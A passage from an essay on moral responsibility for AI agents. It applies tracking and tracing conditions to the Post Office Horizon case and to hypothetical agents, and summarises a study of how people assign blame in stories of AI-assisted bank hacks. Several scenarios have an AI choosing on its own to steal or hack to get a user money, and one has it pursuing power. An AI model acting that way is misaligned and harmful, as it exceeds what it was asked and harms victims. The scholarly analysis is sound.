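Horizon failed the tracking condition badly. The postmasters' complaints were strong reasons to doubt its figures, but for years they did not change how the Post Office used those figures. It is less clear whether Horizon met the tracing condition. Some people at Fujitsu understood the faults, but they may not have understood their own part in the court cases that followed.

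In the version where Dan wanted only to sell his furniture, the agent responded to his wish for money and not to the obvious reasons against stealing, so it failed the tracking condition. It also failed the tracing condition if Dan had no idea what it could do and the designer had given no thought to her own responsibility. These failures don't settle whom the police should charge, but they are a reason to ask who released or used the agent in this state, and whether that person should have known better. The standard is more useful to someone designing a process than to someone looking for a culprit. For example, a marketplace that showed Mia what the envelope contained would let her objections affect the result.

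The tracking condition also has to specify whose reasons count. If Dan wants to rob pensioners, an agent that helps him responds perfectly to his wishes. The word "moral" in the condition is meant to rule this out, but people who agree that theft is wrong may disagree about whether an agent should, say, help a landlord evict a tenant who is behind with the rent.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge cases somewhat like Dan's. In five online experiments, British and American participants read a short story about a fictional bank being hacked. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Different groups read different versions of the story. Each version in the table had about 50 to 90 readers, though the group sizes in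 the paper don't all add up.

| Version of the story | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When either a person or an AI ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated the person as the greater cause in both roles. When the first party asked only for money and the second chose to hack, participants rated the second as the greater cause, by a much larger margin when it was the person. The ratings hardly changed in another version where the AI also chose its own goal of gaining power. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom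 to do otherwise, but think a human can always refuse.

Another experiment added a developer who had released the AI even though tests showed that it could attack banks. Participants rated the developer 78 and the user who ordered the hack 86 for causing the losses, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated him lower if the story included a careless developer.

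Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible even when an AI plays the leading part. But Matthias asked whether anyone deserves the blame, and people can blame somebody who doesn't deserve it, as happens in the moral crumple zone.

Average blame for the user who had asked only for money was 50 among people who read about a single AI, but 28 among those who read about an AI made of two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. This difference seems irrelevant to how much blame the user deserves, since he made the same request in both versions.

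Such studies are still useful, because courts often rely on common sense about causes, and jurors bring these habits of judgment with them. But every human hacker in the stories knew he was hacking a bank, so the results don't show how people would judge Mia. If jurors applied to her the high ratings given to a person who acts on an AI's orders, they might treat her more harshly than she deserves. Her lawyer would have to keep their attention on what the listing told her and what she could have found out.
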